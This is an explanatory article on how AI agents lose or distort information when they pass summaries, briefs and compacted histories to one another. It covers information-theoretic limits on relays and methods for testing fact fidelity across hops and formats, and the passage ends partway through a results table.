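# Information loss when AI models pass content to one another, and how to test fidelity

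## What passing content between models involves, and what can be lost

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. An AI agent is such a model working on a task over many steps, usually with tools such as web search or a code editor. An agent can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, the context window, is one reason developers split long tasks among several agents, or among several runs of one agent. The agents or runs then have to share what they have found, mostly in writing. One model writes a summary or instructions, or fills in a form, and another model continues from that text, usually without seeing the material it was based on.

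In a relay, one model passes content to another in a new text or encoding that replaces the original. The original content is the source, what the first model passes on is the message, and the model that must work from the message is the receiver. One step of a relay is a hop, and several hops in a row make a chain. Fidelity is how far the message preserves the source's stated and implied meaning. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, describes multi-agent systems as fundamentally relay systems, because planners, executors and reviewers re-encode the important information whenever it passes from one to another.

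Information can be lost between models because the receiving model sees the message instead of the source. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had series of agents play small text games with hidden rules, each agent taking over from the last. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier attempts, the series did as well as a single agent that kept its whole history. When each received only a 300-character note from the previous agent, the series learned less.

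### Where relays occur

The most familiar relay is a sub-agent's report. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans the research and starts three to five sub-agents that search in parallel. Each sub-agent reads in its own context window, then condenses its findings for the lead agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, works similarly. *Create custom subagents*, also from Anthropic, recommends a sub-agent for side tasks that would otherwise flood the main conversation with search results, logs or file contents. The sub-agent returns only a summary. Anthropic's documentation for developers who build their own agents states that tool calls and their results stay inside the sub-agent and that the parent receives only the sub-agent's final message.

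The lead agent also passes content to sub-agents, in the form of a brief. A sub-agent normally starts with an empty conversation, so anything the lead agent has learned about the user's wishes has to be in the brief. Anthropic found that short briefs didn't convey enough. When the instruction was "research the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead agent had the user's full query and a research plan but passed on little of either.

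A relay can also take place inside what looks like one agent. In compaction, a model replaces a long conversation history with a short summary so that it can continue. The same model writes and reads the summary, but it can no longer see the history, so it depends on the summary as much as a different model would. Liu uses "handoff" for compaction, long-term memory notes, sub-agents' reports and takeovers of unfinished work, treating them all as one operation in which an agent compresses what it has learned and a successor continues from the text without having had the experience. In the narrower sense, a handoff is only the takeover, in which one agent continues another's unfinished work from what that agent left behind.

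Models also pass content on by translating and retelling it. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) points out that one model may condense a news report, another may rewrite it, and a third may reformat it for a different audience, while the person at the end reads only the last version. Such a chain can form without planning, whenever one system's output becomes another's input.

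### Paraphrase, summary and re-encoding

A model can do three things to content on its way through a relay, and the standard for a good result differs between them.

A paraphrase is supposed to change the wording and keep all of the content, so even a small change in what the text commits its writer to is an error. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes paraphrases as different angles on the same underlying meaning. It links them to what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called the mode of presentation, the idea that two descriptions can refer to the same thing but present it differently.

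A summary leaves things out on purpose, so a missing detail is a fault only if the receiver needed it. The writer has to guess what the receiver will need, often before anyone knows. Two people who agree on every fact in a summary can therefore still disagree about its quality.

Re-encoding puts the same content into another form, such as another language, a vector (a list of numbers that a model can process directly) or JSON (a text format of named fields and values). Zeng compared five forms for the same briefs: free prose, prose with an instruction to convey every fact and keep names and numbers verbatim, JSON with six fixed fields, subject-predicate-object lines, and flat key-value lines. The form can constrain the content. For example, a fault report with a field for "cause" but none for confidence has no place for the "possibly" in "possibly the seal".

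Real relays mix these operations. A sub-agent that reads twenty web pages in German and returns five lines of English JSON has summarised, paraphrased and re-encoded the content in one step. If a fact in the output is wrong, it can be hard to tell which operation introduced the error.

### Five kinds of loss

Suppose that an agent in a maintenance system holds this source:

> Pump B failed in 2 of the 14 tests run below 5 °C. The seal may be the cause. Do not restart the pump until Ortiz approves.

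It sends this message to the agent that schedules repairs:

> Pump B fails in the cold because of a bad seal. Ortiz will approve the restart.

The message has all five kinds of loss, even though it keeps every noun that seems to matter: the pump, the cold, the seal, Ortiz and the restart. It is less than two-thirds as long as the original.

| Kind of loss | What happens | In the source | In the message |
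|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Content of the source has no counterpart in the message | "2 of the 14 tests"; "Do not restart the pump" | Nothing |
| Alteration | Content reappears with a different value or meaning | The restart must wait "until Ortiz approves" | "Ortiz will approve the restart" |
| Addition | The message contains a claim that the source neither states nor implies | Nothing on the condition of the seal | "a bad seal" |
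| Shift of certainty | A claim stays but becomes more or less definite | "may be the cause" | "because of" |
| Shift of scope | A claim stays but covers more or fewer cases | Two failures among 14 tests below 5 °C | "fails in the cold" |

The message would seriously mislead the scheduling agent. The agent should conclude from the source that the pump failed in about one cold test in seven, that the cause is still unknown, and that the pump stays off until a particular person agrees. If it had only the message, it would reasonably order a new seal, expect trouble on every cold morning and prepare the restart.

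Shifts of certainty and scope are kinds of alteration, but they have separate names because they leave in place the words that a simple check looks for. A program that searched the message for "Pump B", "seal" and "Ortiz" would find all three and report success. Ghafouri and Ferrara found the same pattern when they had Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, retell a 195-word news item along chains of 100 hops. The name of the city survived in every chain, while hedged phrases such as "likely to increase" had a half-life of one hop. The item contained only two such hedges, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Certainty can also fall. In their separate experiment on texts about artificial sweeteners, strongly worded versions became milder along the chain, while cautious ones became firmer.

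Some changes fit more than one category. "Ortiz will approve the restart" turns a condition into a forecast, which is an alteration, but a strict grader could count it as an addition because it makes a new claim about what Ortiz will do. It also hides an omission, since a reader who takes approval for granted has no reason to suspect that there was a prohibition. Graders need to agree beforehand on how to count such cases, or they will report different totals for the same message.

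A message can lose only information that its writer had. If the maintenance agent had never seen the results of the 14 tests, a message without them would be less useful but still faithful. Liu makes this point about unfinished work, where a bad note may mean that the writer understood the task but explained it badly, or that it never understood the task. On real tasks, an outsider usually cannot tell which. Liu therefore used invented games whose rules form a finite list of facts, and marked each fact as right, wrong or absent in every note.

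### Why the receiver rarely notices

A receiver could detect a loss by comparing the message with the source, or by finding something odd in the message itself. In a relay, the receiver normally can't make the comparison, because the source is in another context window or compaction has removed it. An exception is the research product that Anthropic describes, where a separate agent adds the citations at the end. That agent works from both the documents and the finished report, so it can see where they disagree.

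Inspecting the message alone catches much less. Language models write fluent prose whether or not the content is right, and the pump message is grammatical, plausible and free of contradictions. Zeng explains the problem using a brief that names the wrong person as the owner of a task. However carefully the receiver reads, it cannot recover the correct name, because no other fact in the brief entails it. Deadlines, dosages, test counts and most other details in working documents also seldom follow from the sentences around them.

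Omissions are even harder to see, because a message that has lost the restart rule looks exactly like one from a site that has no such rule. A shift in certainty is invisible for a similar reason. An engineer who had opened the pump and found a bad seal would also write "because of a bad seal".

The receiving model can detect some losses. A message may contradict itself, leave a required field empty, or refer to a "second option" when it has described only one. The receiver can also use general knowledge to detect errors such as a physically impossible temperature. It can then send a question back, provided that the system allows questions and the writer still has the source.

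People have the same difficulty. When Ghafouri and Ferrara gave participants original texts or texts that had passed through 100 hops, the participants rated the relayed versions more credible and more polished but recalled fewer facts from them. This is indirect evidence about models, because the readers were human and the chains were far longer than most working systems would use. Ghafouri and Ferrara also allow that readers may take brevity as a warning, since the news item had shrunk from 195 words to about 50. A receiver that doesn't know the original length can't notice that the text has shrunk.

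### How much multi-agent failure comes from lost information

Writers on this subject often cite a figure from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) to argue that relays matter. The team collected logs of multi-agent systems that used models from 2024 and 2025 to work on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks. Human experts read about 150 of these logs closely and developed a list of 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, inter-agent misalignment and task verification. Three annotators who applied the finished list independently agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A language model then did most of the labelling, with a kappa of 0.77 against the experts. The conference version of the paper reports more than 1,600 annotated logs.

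Inter-agent misalignment accounted for 36.9 percent of the failures in the April 2025 version and about 32.3 percent in the October 2025 revision. Zeng cites "over a third", which matches the older version. The definitions of the six failure modes in this group do not support Liu's stronger claim that the analysis attributes a large share of failures to what agents lose or misread between them.

| Failure mode | Definition, in short | Does content go missing between agents? |
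|---|---|---|
| Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without good reason, and progress may vanish | Sometimes |
| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent meets unclear or incomplete data and acts without asking | Perhaps earlier; the failure itself is the receiver's |
| Task derailment | An agent drifts away from the objective | No |
| Information withholding | An agent does not share data that others need | Yes, an omission |
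| Ignored input | An agent disregards what another agent told it | No, the message arrived |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's actions do not follow from its own reasoning | No, this happens inside one agent |

Reasoning-action mismatch is the largest item in the group, with 13.2 percent of all labels in the October version, about two-fifths of the group's total. Information withholding, the mode closest to a loss in a relay, has 0.85 percent. Loss of conversation history is also relevant, since it covers cases where an agent's context is cut off unexpectedly and it falls back to an earlier state of the discussion. It has 2.8 percent, and Cemri and colleagues place it under system design, outside the group that people quote. Information withholding and loss of conversation history together make up less than 4 percent of all labels.

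That small number does not show that information loss is rare, because the annotators looked for behaviour that made a run fail and did not check each message against its source. If one agent dropped a "may" and a later agent treated the claim as certain, the annotators would most likely have labelled the later mistake, such as a faulty verification. The taxonomy supports the claim that coordination between agents often goes wrong, but it does not measure how often content is lost or altered.

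The two ideas differ even more in a later study of agents that debate a question over several rounds. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified 3,211 failed debates among open-weight models, mostly with automatic labels that they checked against human annotators on a sample of 200. In 94.9 percent of these debates, agents failed to recover from an error or take up a correction, and in 83.4 percent they reached faulty agreement, such as by settling on an answer too early. In many of the debates, an agent gave the right answer and the group abandoned it. The researchers reasonably count this as a communication failure, but the content had reached the other agents intact.

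## What a message must contain for the receiver to decide correctly

When an agent decides wrongly after a relay, either the message contained too little information or the agent misused a message that contained enough. The wrong answer looks the same either way. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, can distinguish the two cases because it gives the best result any receiver could reach from a given message. If the receiver does worse than that, missing information cannot be the whole explanation.

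### How much a message can carry

Entropy measures uncertainty. If Y is the fact that the receiver has to decide on, and p(y) is the probability of each value it could have, the entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

A yes-or-no question with even odds has an entropy of log 2. With natural logarithms this is about 0.69, and the unit is the nat; 0.69 nats equal one bit. A question with a certain answer has an entropy of zero. H(Y | M) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who has read the message M. Mutual information is the amount by which the message reduced the uncertainty:

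I(Y; M) = H(Y) − H(Y | M)

Conditional mutual information, I(Y; X | M) = H(Y | M) − H(Y | M, X), measures how much someone who already has the message M could still learn about Y from the source X. In a relay, this is the information about Y that the message lost.

In the pump example from the previous section, suppose that half of all maintenance reports forbid a restart, and that the writer's messages always omit the prohibition and give no other hint of it. Someone with the report knows whether a restart is allowed, so their uncertainty is zero. Someone with only the message faces even odds, an uncertainty of 0.69 nats. The message has therefore lost all 0.69 nats of the report's information about whether a restart is allowed.

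Now suppose that the writer produces M from X alone, and that the receiver produces its answer A from M alone. Then

I(X; A) ≤ I(X; M) and I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X)

By the data processing inequality, a receiver that sees only the message M cannot have more information about the source X than M contains, and M cannot contain more information about Y than X does. The second limit follows from the identity I(Y; X) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; X | M), because the last term is never negative.

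The inequality has two practical limits. First, it applies only when the receiver has no other way to learn about Y, such as a database it can query or knowledge from training. Second, it concerns the information available in the message, and real models do not use everything available. A good summary can therefore help a real receiver even though it contains less than the source. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), small models condensed long synthetic patient histories before another model answered questions about them. With summaries from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the answers were 4 percentage points more accurate than those OpenAI's GPT-4o gave from the full histories.

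### When truthful probabilities lose the answer

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) divides successful communication into three requirements. Sufficiency means that the form of the message can hold the information the decision needs. Selection means that the writer finds the relevant evidence and sends it. Utilisation means that the receiver correctly uses what it received. Chu and Shen built small synthetic tasks for which a program can calculate the ideal answer exactly, so they could check each requirement separately.

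Their test of sufficiency concerns agents that pass on a probability in place of their evidence. In their notation, Y is a yes-or-no outcome, S is the information that all agents share, and U is the agents' private evidence taken together. P* is the list of probabilities that the agents would report if each reasoned perfectly from S and its own part of U. Chu and Shen score the final prediction by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the true outcome. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a prediction of 50 percent costs 0.69 nats. The lowest average log loss that anyone can reach from some information equals the entropy that remains given that information. The reporting loss is the difference between the best result from the probabilities and the best result from the evidence:

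Δ_P = H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U) = I(Y; U | S, P*)

The second equality holds because anyone who has S and U can work out P*, so adding P* to them changes nothing.

In the simplest example, two agents must determine whether a customer received the type of connector they ordered. One agent knows which of two types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type the warehouse delivered. Each type is equally likely on both sides. The agent that sees an order for type A reasons that the delivery is equally likely to be A or B, so it reports a 50 percent probability of a match. It would report the same for type B, and so would the other agent for either delivery. Because both reports are always 50 percent, the receiver can't learn from them whether the types match. A receiver with only the reports has log 2 nats of uncertainty left, while one with the two types has none, so Δ_P is log 2,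 about 0.69 nats. A grader that checked each report against its writer's evidence would still find both correct.

Probabilities are enough when each agent's evidence bears on the outcome independently of the others'. In Chu and Shen's monitoring task, a machine is faulty or sound with even odds, all agents see a shared inspection, and each of three agents reads a private sensor that is right 70 percent of the time. A final decision-maker can combine the three reports exactly with this formula, in which n is the number of agents and logit p = log(p / (1 − p)):

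logit Pr(Y = 1 | S, U) = Σ logit P*ᵢ − (n − 1) logit Pr(Y = 1 | S)

Suppose a shared inspection with 75 percent reliability indicates a fault, which makes the odds 3 to 1. Each of three agents also has a sensor that indicates a fault, which multiplies the odds by 7/3, so each agent reports 7 to 1, or 87.5 percent. Multiplying the three reports gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice corrects for this and gives about 38 to 1, or 97 percent, the same answer someone with all the readings would reach. In the experiment, Alibaba's open-weight models Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B both reported the right probabilities, and the formula recovered the ideal answer in all 32 combinations of readings.

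The result was very different in the larger version of the connector task, where an order and a product each had a connector type, a capacity and a temperature rating, and the product had to match or meet all three. The formula gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases using the agents' probabilities, while the receiving model was right in all 60 when a program forwarded the specifications themselves. Only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible, so answering "incompatible" every time would be right about as often as the formula was. Both Qwen models had again reported exact probabilities, so the whole gap came from sending probabilities instead of specifications.

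A third task checked whether Δ_P predicts how large the penalty is. Chu and Shen varied how much of the evidence became informative only when the two agents' parts were combined. Across nine settings, with reporting losses from 0 to 0.69 nats, the penalty measured for Qwen3.5-27B stayed within 0.02 nats of the calculated value. Agreement was much worse for Qwen3.5-9B, whose probability estimates were often inaccurate and which gave 19 invalid answers out of 288 when it had all the evidence. The formula gives the loss due to the form of the message and doesn't include the errors that a weaker model adds.

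A sub-agent's verdict or confidence score can be accurate and still be useless if the decision depends on how that sub-agent's facts relate to another's.

### When the writer does not know the question

A message format may be able to express any single fact but lack room for all of them, so the writer has to choose which to include. In the lookup task, it must do this without knowing which fact the receiver will need. One agent holds a manual that assigns a yes-or-no service decision to each of K error codes, and another agent knows which code a machine is showing. If only the agent with the manual may write, its message has to support an answer for any code. Each entry is one bit, so a manual with 64 unrelated entries takes 64 bits to send. Even if the receiver may sometimes be wrong, the required length still grows at least in proportion to K, written Ω(K). If the agent with the code writes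 first, it needs log₂ K bits to name the code, which is 6 bits for 64 entries, and the reply takes one bit.

Chu and Shen tested this with manuals of 16 and 64 entries and a limit of 64 tokens (word pieces) on everything delivered. The messages listed entries as labelled rows, such as "E017=1". The full 64-entry manual takes 460 tokens in this form, and only seven rows fit within the limit. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-27B when the manual's holder did not know the code at the start.

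| Entries in the manual | What the receiver got | Limit on delivered tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or 64 | As many labelled rows as fit, chosen without knowing the code | 64 | 74 of 100 |
| 16 or 64 | The row that the other agent had asked for | 64 | 100 of 100 |
| 16 or 64 | The whole manual in a compact code | 64 | 50 of 50 |
| 1,024 | The part of the manual that fits, in a compact code | 64 | 18 of 25 |
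| 1,024 | The whole manual in a compact code | 256 | 22 of 25 |
| 1,024 | The same, with more room for reasoning | 256 | 25 of 25 |
| 1,024 | The row that the other agent had asked for | 64 | 25 of 25 |

The requested row was among the seven in only 29 of the 100 cases, so many of the 74 correct answers were guesses. When both agents knew the code from the start, both methods scored 100 of 100, which confirms that the missing question had caused the difference. When a model, Qwen3.5-27B, chose the rows, it sent 4.9 on average and included the requested one in 19 cases, and the number of correct answers fell to 69.

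The compact code, hexadecimal notation, removes the advantage of asking first. It packs four yes-or-no entries into one character, so a 64-entry manual and the error code together take 28 to 33 tokens. The mathematical limit is measured in bits, and labelled rows use far more than one bit per entry. Before concluding that agents need another round of questions, a designer can check whether a denser message would hold everything.

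Asking also took more computation, with three model calls instead of one. On the smaller manuals, Qwen3.5-27B used about 12,200 tokens of computation per case when asking, against 4,700 when rows were sent unasked. Asking can also fail because a model omits the code. Google's Gemma-4-E4B did this in 32 of 50 exchanges, mostly by sending an empty message. It got 35 right when it was supposed to ask first and 37 without asking, but it answered correctly in all 16 exchanges where both the code and the requested row arrived. Qwen3.5-9B sometimes omitted the code too. In 17 of the 18 resulting errors, the receiver gave its wrong answer with complete certainty.

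Compaction has the same structure as the lookup task, because the agent writes the summary before it knows what the user will ask next. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any set of possible later questions and any tolerated error rate, the smallest sufficient summary is exactly as long as the shortest one-way message in the corresponding communication problem. They also prove that a summary that only selects items from the history can need more space than one that may rewrite it freely.

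One experiment compared a working system with the limit. Anthropic's compaction service received 15,000 items and was told that the only later questions would be whether a given item was in the set. Answers from the compacted text were close to random guessing, while a Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, made far fewer errors in the same space. A control experiment showed that the errors came from the compaction step. This was a stress test and is a poor guide to ordinary sessions, because few users need a summary to preserve thousands of arbitrary items. But it shows that a model may fail to find an efficient encoding even when it knows what kind of question is coming.

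An agent that has compacted its history could in principle ask first as well, because most systems keep the full record in storage. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that having Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 write a fresh 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history for a single question would cost about $13 and take 26 minutes. Searching the record for one item would be much cheaper, but the agent would have to suspect that the summary had left that item out.

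### When everything arrives and the answer is still wrong

The 1,024-entry manual shows a failure of utilisation. In compact code it took 233 to 251 tokens, within the limit of 256, so the receiver had every entry as well as the error code. It still answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly, with two confident errors and one tie. Chu and Shen repeated the test with identical prompts but raised the receiver's reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, and it answered all 25 correctly. The repeat rules out a loss in the message and shows that the receiver needed more reasoning to decode it, though with 25 cases the size of the effect is uncertain. A dense code thus makes omission less likely but reading harder. In other relays, the receiver can read everything and still be misled because the message itself is wrong.

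Chu and Shen locate such failures with two checks. They list which of the necessary facts reached the receiver, and they give the same model all the evidence directly to see whether it can solve the case. In a version of the order-and-product task where agents wrote in turn, Qwen3.5-27B got 53 of 60 right. In all seven errors, the receiver lacked a necessary fact, and the model solved all seven cases once it had the full specifications. The facts were lost because the first agent's instructions advised it to send at most two, although it had three relevant facts and all three would have fitted into its share of the token limit.

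Without such checks, a poor group result is hard to interpret. Chu and Shen cite HiddenBench, a benchmark in which Li, Naito and Shirado split the facts needed for a decision among several agents. Across 15 models, the groups reached 30.1 percent accuracy, while single agents with all the facts reached 80.7 percent. The difference shows that something went wrong between the agents, but a failure to meet any of the three requirements could have caused it.

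The clean separation in Chu and Shen's experiments depends partly on their design. A program copied the facts that the agents selected, so no agent could introduce errors by paraphrasing them. The main results also come from single runs of three fairly small models on invented cases. The calculated limits hold for any model, but how far each model falls short of them must be measured separately.

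### Limits on delegated planning

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) applies the same reasoning to whole networks of planners, workers and reviewers. It proves that without new information from outside, no such network can beat an ideal single decision-maker that has all the network's information. When all agents start from the same evidence and the last one receives a message of limited size, designing the network amounts to choosing how to encode that evidence in the message, and any loss comes from what the encoding leaves out.

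Under log loss, the cost of replacing the source X with the message M is I(Y; X | M), the quantity defined at the start of this section. Chu and Shen's reporting loss is the special case in which the message consists of the shared information and the agents' probabilities. Along a chain of messages M₁, M₂, …, M_L, with M₀ as the source, the costs add up:

total loss = Σ I(Y; Mₖ₋₁ | Mₖ), for k from 1 to L

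Every term is zero or positive. A hop that keeps everything relevant to the decision therefore adds no loss, and a long chain need not be worse than a short one. A later hop cannot recover what an earlier one lost unless an agent obtains new information.

For the same reason, Ao and colleagues conclude that a reviewer can raise the best achievable result by running a test or consulting a database, but not by only rereading the message. On questions about 200 fictional entities, a lookup tool raised accuracy from 24.3 to 82.7 percent. The theorem concerns ideal decision-makers, so a second reading can still help a real model get closer to the limit. Chu and Shen's receiver improved from 22 to 25 correct answers by reasoning longer about the same message.

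Ao and colleagues also report that accuracy falls steeply along relays. They used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and 200 four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Agents in the chain | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.7% |
| 2 | 41.2% |
| 3 | 43.5% |
| 5 | 22.5% |

Most of the drop in accuracy came with the first hop, and the chain of three agents did slightly better than the chain of two, although the paper describes each additional stage as lowering accuracy. With five agents, accuracy was no better than the 25 percent expected from guessing.

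The set-up explains much of this. In the three-agent chain, the first agent had instructions to analyse the question without answering it. The second agent saw only this analysis, and the third saw only what the second wrote, so neither saw the question or the options unless the analysis repeated them. The longer and shorter chains worked the same way. The experiment shows that a receiver can't choose among options missing from the message it receives. It is weak evidence about how much information a normal relay loses, because few designers would tell the first agent to withhold its conclusion.

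In another version, three agents passed on four probabilities, one for each option. On a subset of 50 questions, this chain scored 75.2 percent, compared with 58.1 percent for the prose chain. Ao and colleagues attribute the gain to the more structured format. But the agents that sent probabilities were in effect passing on an answer, which the first agent in the prose chain was not allowed to give, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the format from that of the instructions.

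Probabilities worked well in the MMLU relay and badly in the connector task because the evidence was distributed differently. The relay's first agent had the whole question, and an ideal reader's probabilities for the four options would contain everything needed to choose among them. In the connector task, each agent had half of the evidence, and the answer depended on how the halves related.

### Scoring summaries by mutual information

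If the amount of information a message carries about its source limits what the receiver can do, an estimate of that amount could be used to score messages. This would not require a list of facts or a particular question. The amount, called the mutual information between message and source, is hard to estimate for long texts, and several groups have tried since 2025.

He and colleagues compare how probable a summary is given its own document with how probable it is given other documents from the same collection. For N documents, they average this quantity over many summaries z and their documents x:

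log p(z | x) − log [(1/N) Σ p(z | x′)]

where x′ runs over all N documents, and a language model supplies the probabilities. A high value means that the summary fits its own document much better than the others. By this measure, summaries by the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 carried 5.5 times as much information per token as those by the 1.5-billion version, and they led to 1.6 times as many correct answers. On web pages, summaries with more mutual information went with lower perplexity (less surprise in the receiving model at the text it had to predict), with a correlation of −0.84.

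The score from He and colleagues cannot exceed log N, which seriously limits its use for testing fidelity. With 20 patient histories, the maximum would be log 20, about 3 nats, and a summary containing only the patient's name could reach it. The score shows that a summary is specific to its document, but near the maximum it cannot show how many facts survived.

In *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion*, Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi (2026) trained a separate model to estimate mutual information without that ceiling. On artificial data with a true value of 50 nats, their method estimated 47.8, while older methods gave between 6 and 33. Across 15 summarising systems, their estimates had a correlation of 0.74 with human ratings of consistency (how well the source supports the summary's statements) and 0.41 with ratings of relevance (whether the summary picked the important content).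 Fifteen systems are a small sample, but the weaker correlation with relevance makes sense, because mutual information gives no extra weight to the particular detail a receiver may need.

Foresti and colleagues also note that mutual information does not detect invented claims, because adding a sentence unrelated to the source leaves it unchanged. It can also miss systematic alterations. If a writer always swapped "approved" and "rejected", its messages would still carry full information about the source, because a receiver that knew about the swap could reverse it. An ordinary receiver would read the messages literally and be wrong every time.

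A simpler method needs no probabilities from the model. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) show a model two texts and ask whether they come from the same source. The score is the share of same-source pairs the model recognises, plus the share of different-source pairs it rejects, minus one. This score should resist manipulation because, by the data processing inequality, an agent that merely distorts its own report cannot increase the information that report shares with someone else's.

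On seven summarisation datasets, Robertson and Koyejo tested whether the score ranked pairs of faithful summaries above pairs in which one was distorted or careless. Its AUC was 0.73 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the same model judged quality with access to the source, its AUC was 0.65 to 0.73. They warn that an agent could raise its score by including as many details from the source as possible, useful or not.

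A score that rewards shared content therefore has to account for length. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (Arda and Yener, 2025) does this with a curve showing the best possible trade-off between a summary's length and its average distortion, or dissimilarity to the original text. The curve depends on how the tester measures dissimilarity. If the measure treats a lost "not" as just one missing word among many, a summary can lie close to the curve and still reverse an instruction.

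## Carrying stated facts through changes of format

Mutual information can show how much a message shares with its source, but not which details it has kept. A test of fact recall can. Fact recall is the share of the source's stated facts that a reader can recover from the message, and measuring it takes four steps:

1. Fix the facts. The tester lists what the source contains before any model writes a message. The safest method is to make the list first and generate the source from it, so that nobody has to decide afterwards what the source contained.
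2. Write closed questions. Each fact gets a question with one short correct answer, such as a name, a number, or yes or no.
3. Let a grader answer from the message alone. The grader is normally a language model. It sees neither the source nor the list, and its instructions are to answer "unknown" if the message doesn't contain the answer.
4. Match the answers by program. The program compares each answer with the list, so no second model has to judge whether the answer is close enough.

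The grader has to stay the same throughout a comparison. If a weaker model graded the weaker relay's messages, a low score could come from poor reading instead of poor messages.

The pump message from the first section scores 3 out of 6 on such a test. It reads, "Pump B fails in the cold because of a bad seal. Ortiz will approve the restart."

| Question | Correct answer | Answer from the message | Match |
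|---|---|---|---|
| Which pump failed? | Pump B | Pump B | Yes |
| In how many tests did it fail? | 2 | Unknown | No |
| How many tests were there? | 14 | Unknown | No |
| Below what temperature did the tests take place? | 5 °C | Unknown | No |
| What is the suspected cause? | The seal | The seal | Yes |
| Who approves the restart? | Ortiz | Ortiz | Yes |

Two of the three answers that match do so despite a loss of information. "The seal" is correct even though the message now states a possibility as a certainty, and "Ortiz" is correct even though the instruction not to restart the pump is missing. The questions covered only a part and a name, so detecting these losses requires questions about certainty and about what follows from the text, which a later section covers.

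The same gap appears in larger tests. For *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios in which agents pass on both working facts and restrictions on their use, such as "for the scheduler only". They had three models summarise each scenario in at most 25 words and scored every item from 0 (absent) to 1 (preserved). The working facts averaged 0.97 to 1.00, and the restrictions 0.56 to 0.69. These summaries would have scored nearly perfectly on a question list that covered only times, names and decisions.

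### Why matching strings is not enough

A simpler measure is string recall, the share of facts whose exact wording appears in the message. It needs no grader, so it is quick to run and gives the same result every time. But it counts legitimate rewording as loss. If a model turns the pump report into key-value lines, "below 5 °C" may become "max_test_temp_c: 5". A search for the original phrase then fails even though the temperature is still there.

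String recall can also overstate fidelity, because a name or number may reappear in the wrong place. If "Ortiz approves the restart" becomes "Ortiz reported the failure", the string "Ortiz" is still there, but the reader can no longer tell who approves the restart.

Zeng measured string recall and fact recall on the same messages and found that string recall can understate or overstate fact recall. When a strong model wrote key-value lines, string recall after six hops was 8.3 percentage points lower than fact recall, because the model had changed the wording but kept the content. With a weak model, string recall was 3 to 5 points higher than fact recall in three of the five formats. Zeng attributes this to messages that kept the right strings but corrupted the relations between them.

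### Six hops in five formats

Zeng's study is the most direct test of whether the format of a message affects how many facts survive. A program generated each source from twelve invented facts, as a short brief about a software migration, an incident or a delivery. A software brief, for example, contained a ticket owner, a reviewer, an old and a new port number, a budget, a deadline and a ban on rolling back the database schema. Because the values were invented, the grader couldn't answer from general knowledge.

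A model rewrote the brief at the first hop in one of the five formats from the first section: free prose, prose with an instruction to convey every fact precisely, JSON with six fixed fields, subject-predicate-object lines, or key-value lines. The model received only the previous message at each of five further hops and had to rewrite the complete brief in the same format. Zeng ran 100 briefs with a strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, and 50 with a weak one, a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. DeepSeek-v4-flash also graded all the messages.

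With the strong model, at least 97.3 percent of the facts survived six hops in every format. Key-value lines lost the most, all of it when the model first converted the brief. Only free prose kept losing facts along the chain, and it lost just 0.4 percentage points between the first hop and the sixth.

Prose written with an instruction to be precise kept the facts as well as JSON did and used fewer tokens. After six hops, the prose messages had kept 100 percent of the facts at an average length of 143 tokens, compared with 99.8 percent and 194 tokens for JSON. The strong model also used about four times as many hidden reasoning tokens per hop to write JSON, 574 against 139. Counting both kinds of token, the prose took about 63 percent fewer tokens. A strong model doesn't need JSON to keep the facts, but JSON may still be the better choice if another program has to read the fields.

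Zeng also checked whether the strong model would lose more if it had other work to do. For 60 briefs, the model first had to explain at each hop which part of the brief was most urgent, and a program removed this analysis before passing the message on. The messages became 24 to 53 percent longer, but fact recall after six hops changed by less than half a point in every format.

These chains lost far less information than those in editing studies, where each hop has to change the text, because the instructions at every hop here were to reproduce the whole brief.

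### Why the format matters more for a weak model

The weak model kept 61 to 82 percent of the facts, depending on the format. The gap between its best and worst formats was 20.5 points, compared with 2.3 points for the strong model. Only 1 percent of the weak model's JSON messages were invalid, so broken syntax didn't cause the wider gap. A system that checks only whether a message is valid JSON would have accepted nearly all of them, even those with missing facts.

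Rigid formats lose more facts at the first hop because converting prose into them is hard for a weak model. After that hop, the instructed prose retained 96.2 percent of the facts, the JSON 80.0 percent and the key-value lines 76.5 percent. But once the facts were in JSON, they mostly stayed there. The table shows how each format changed after the first conversion. The string recall figures were computed without a grading model.

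| Format, weak model | String recall after hop 1 | String recall after hop 6 | Fact recall lost from hop 1 to hop 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with precision instruction | 94.7% | 81.5% | 14.5 points |
| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% | 21.8 points |
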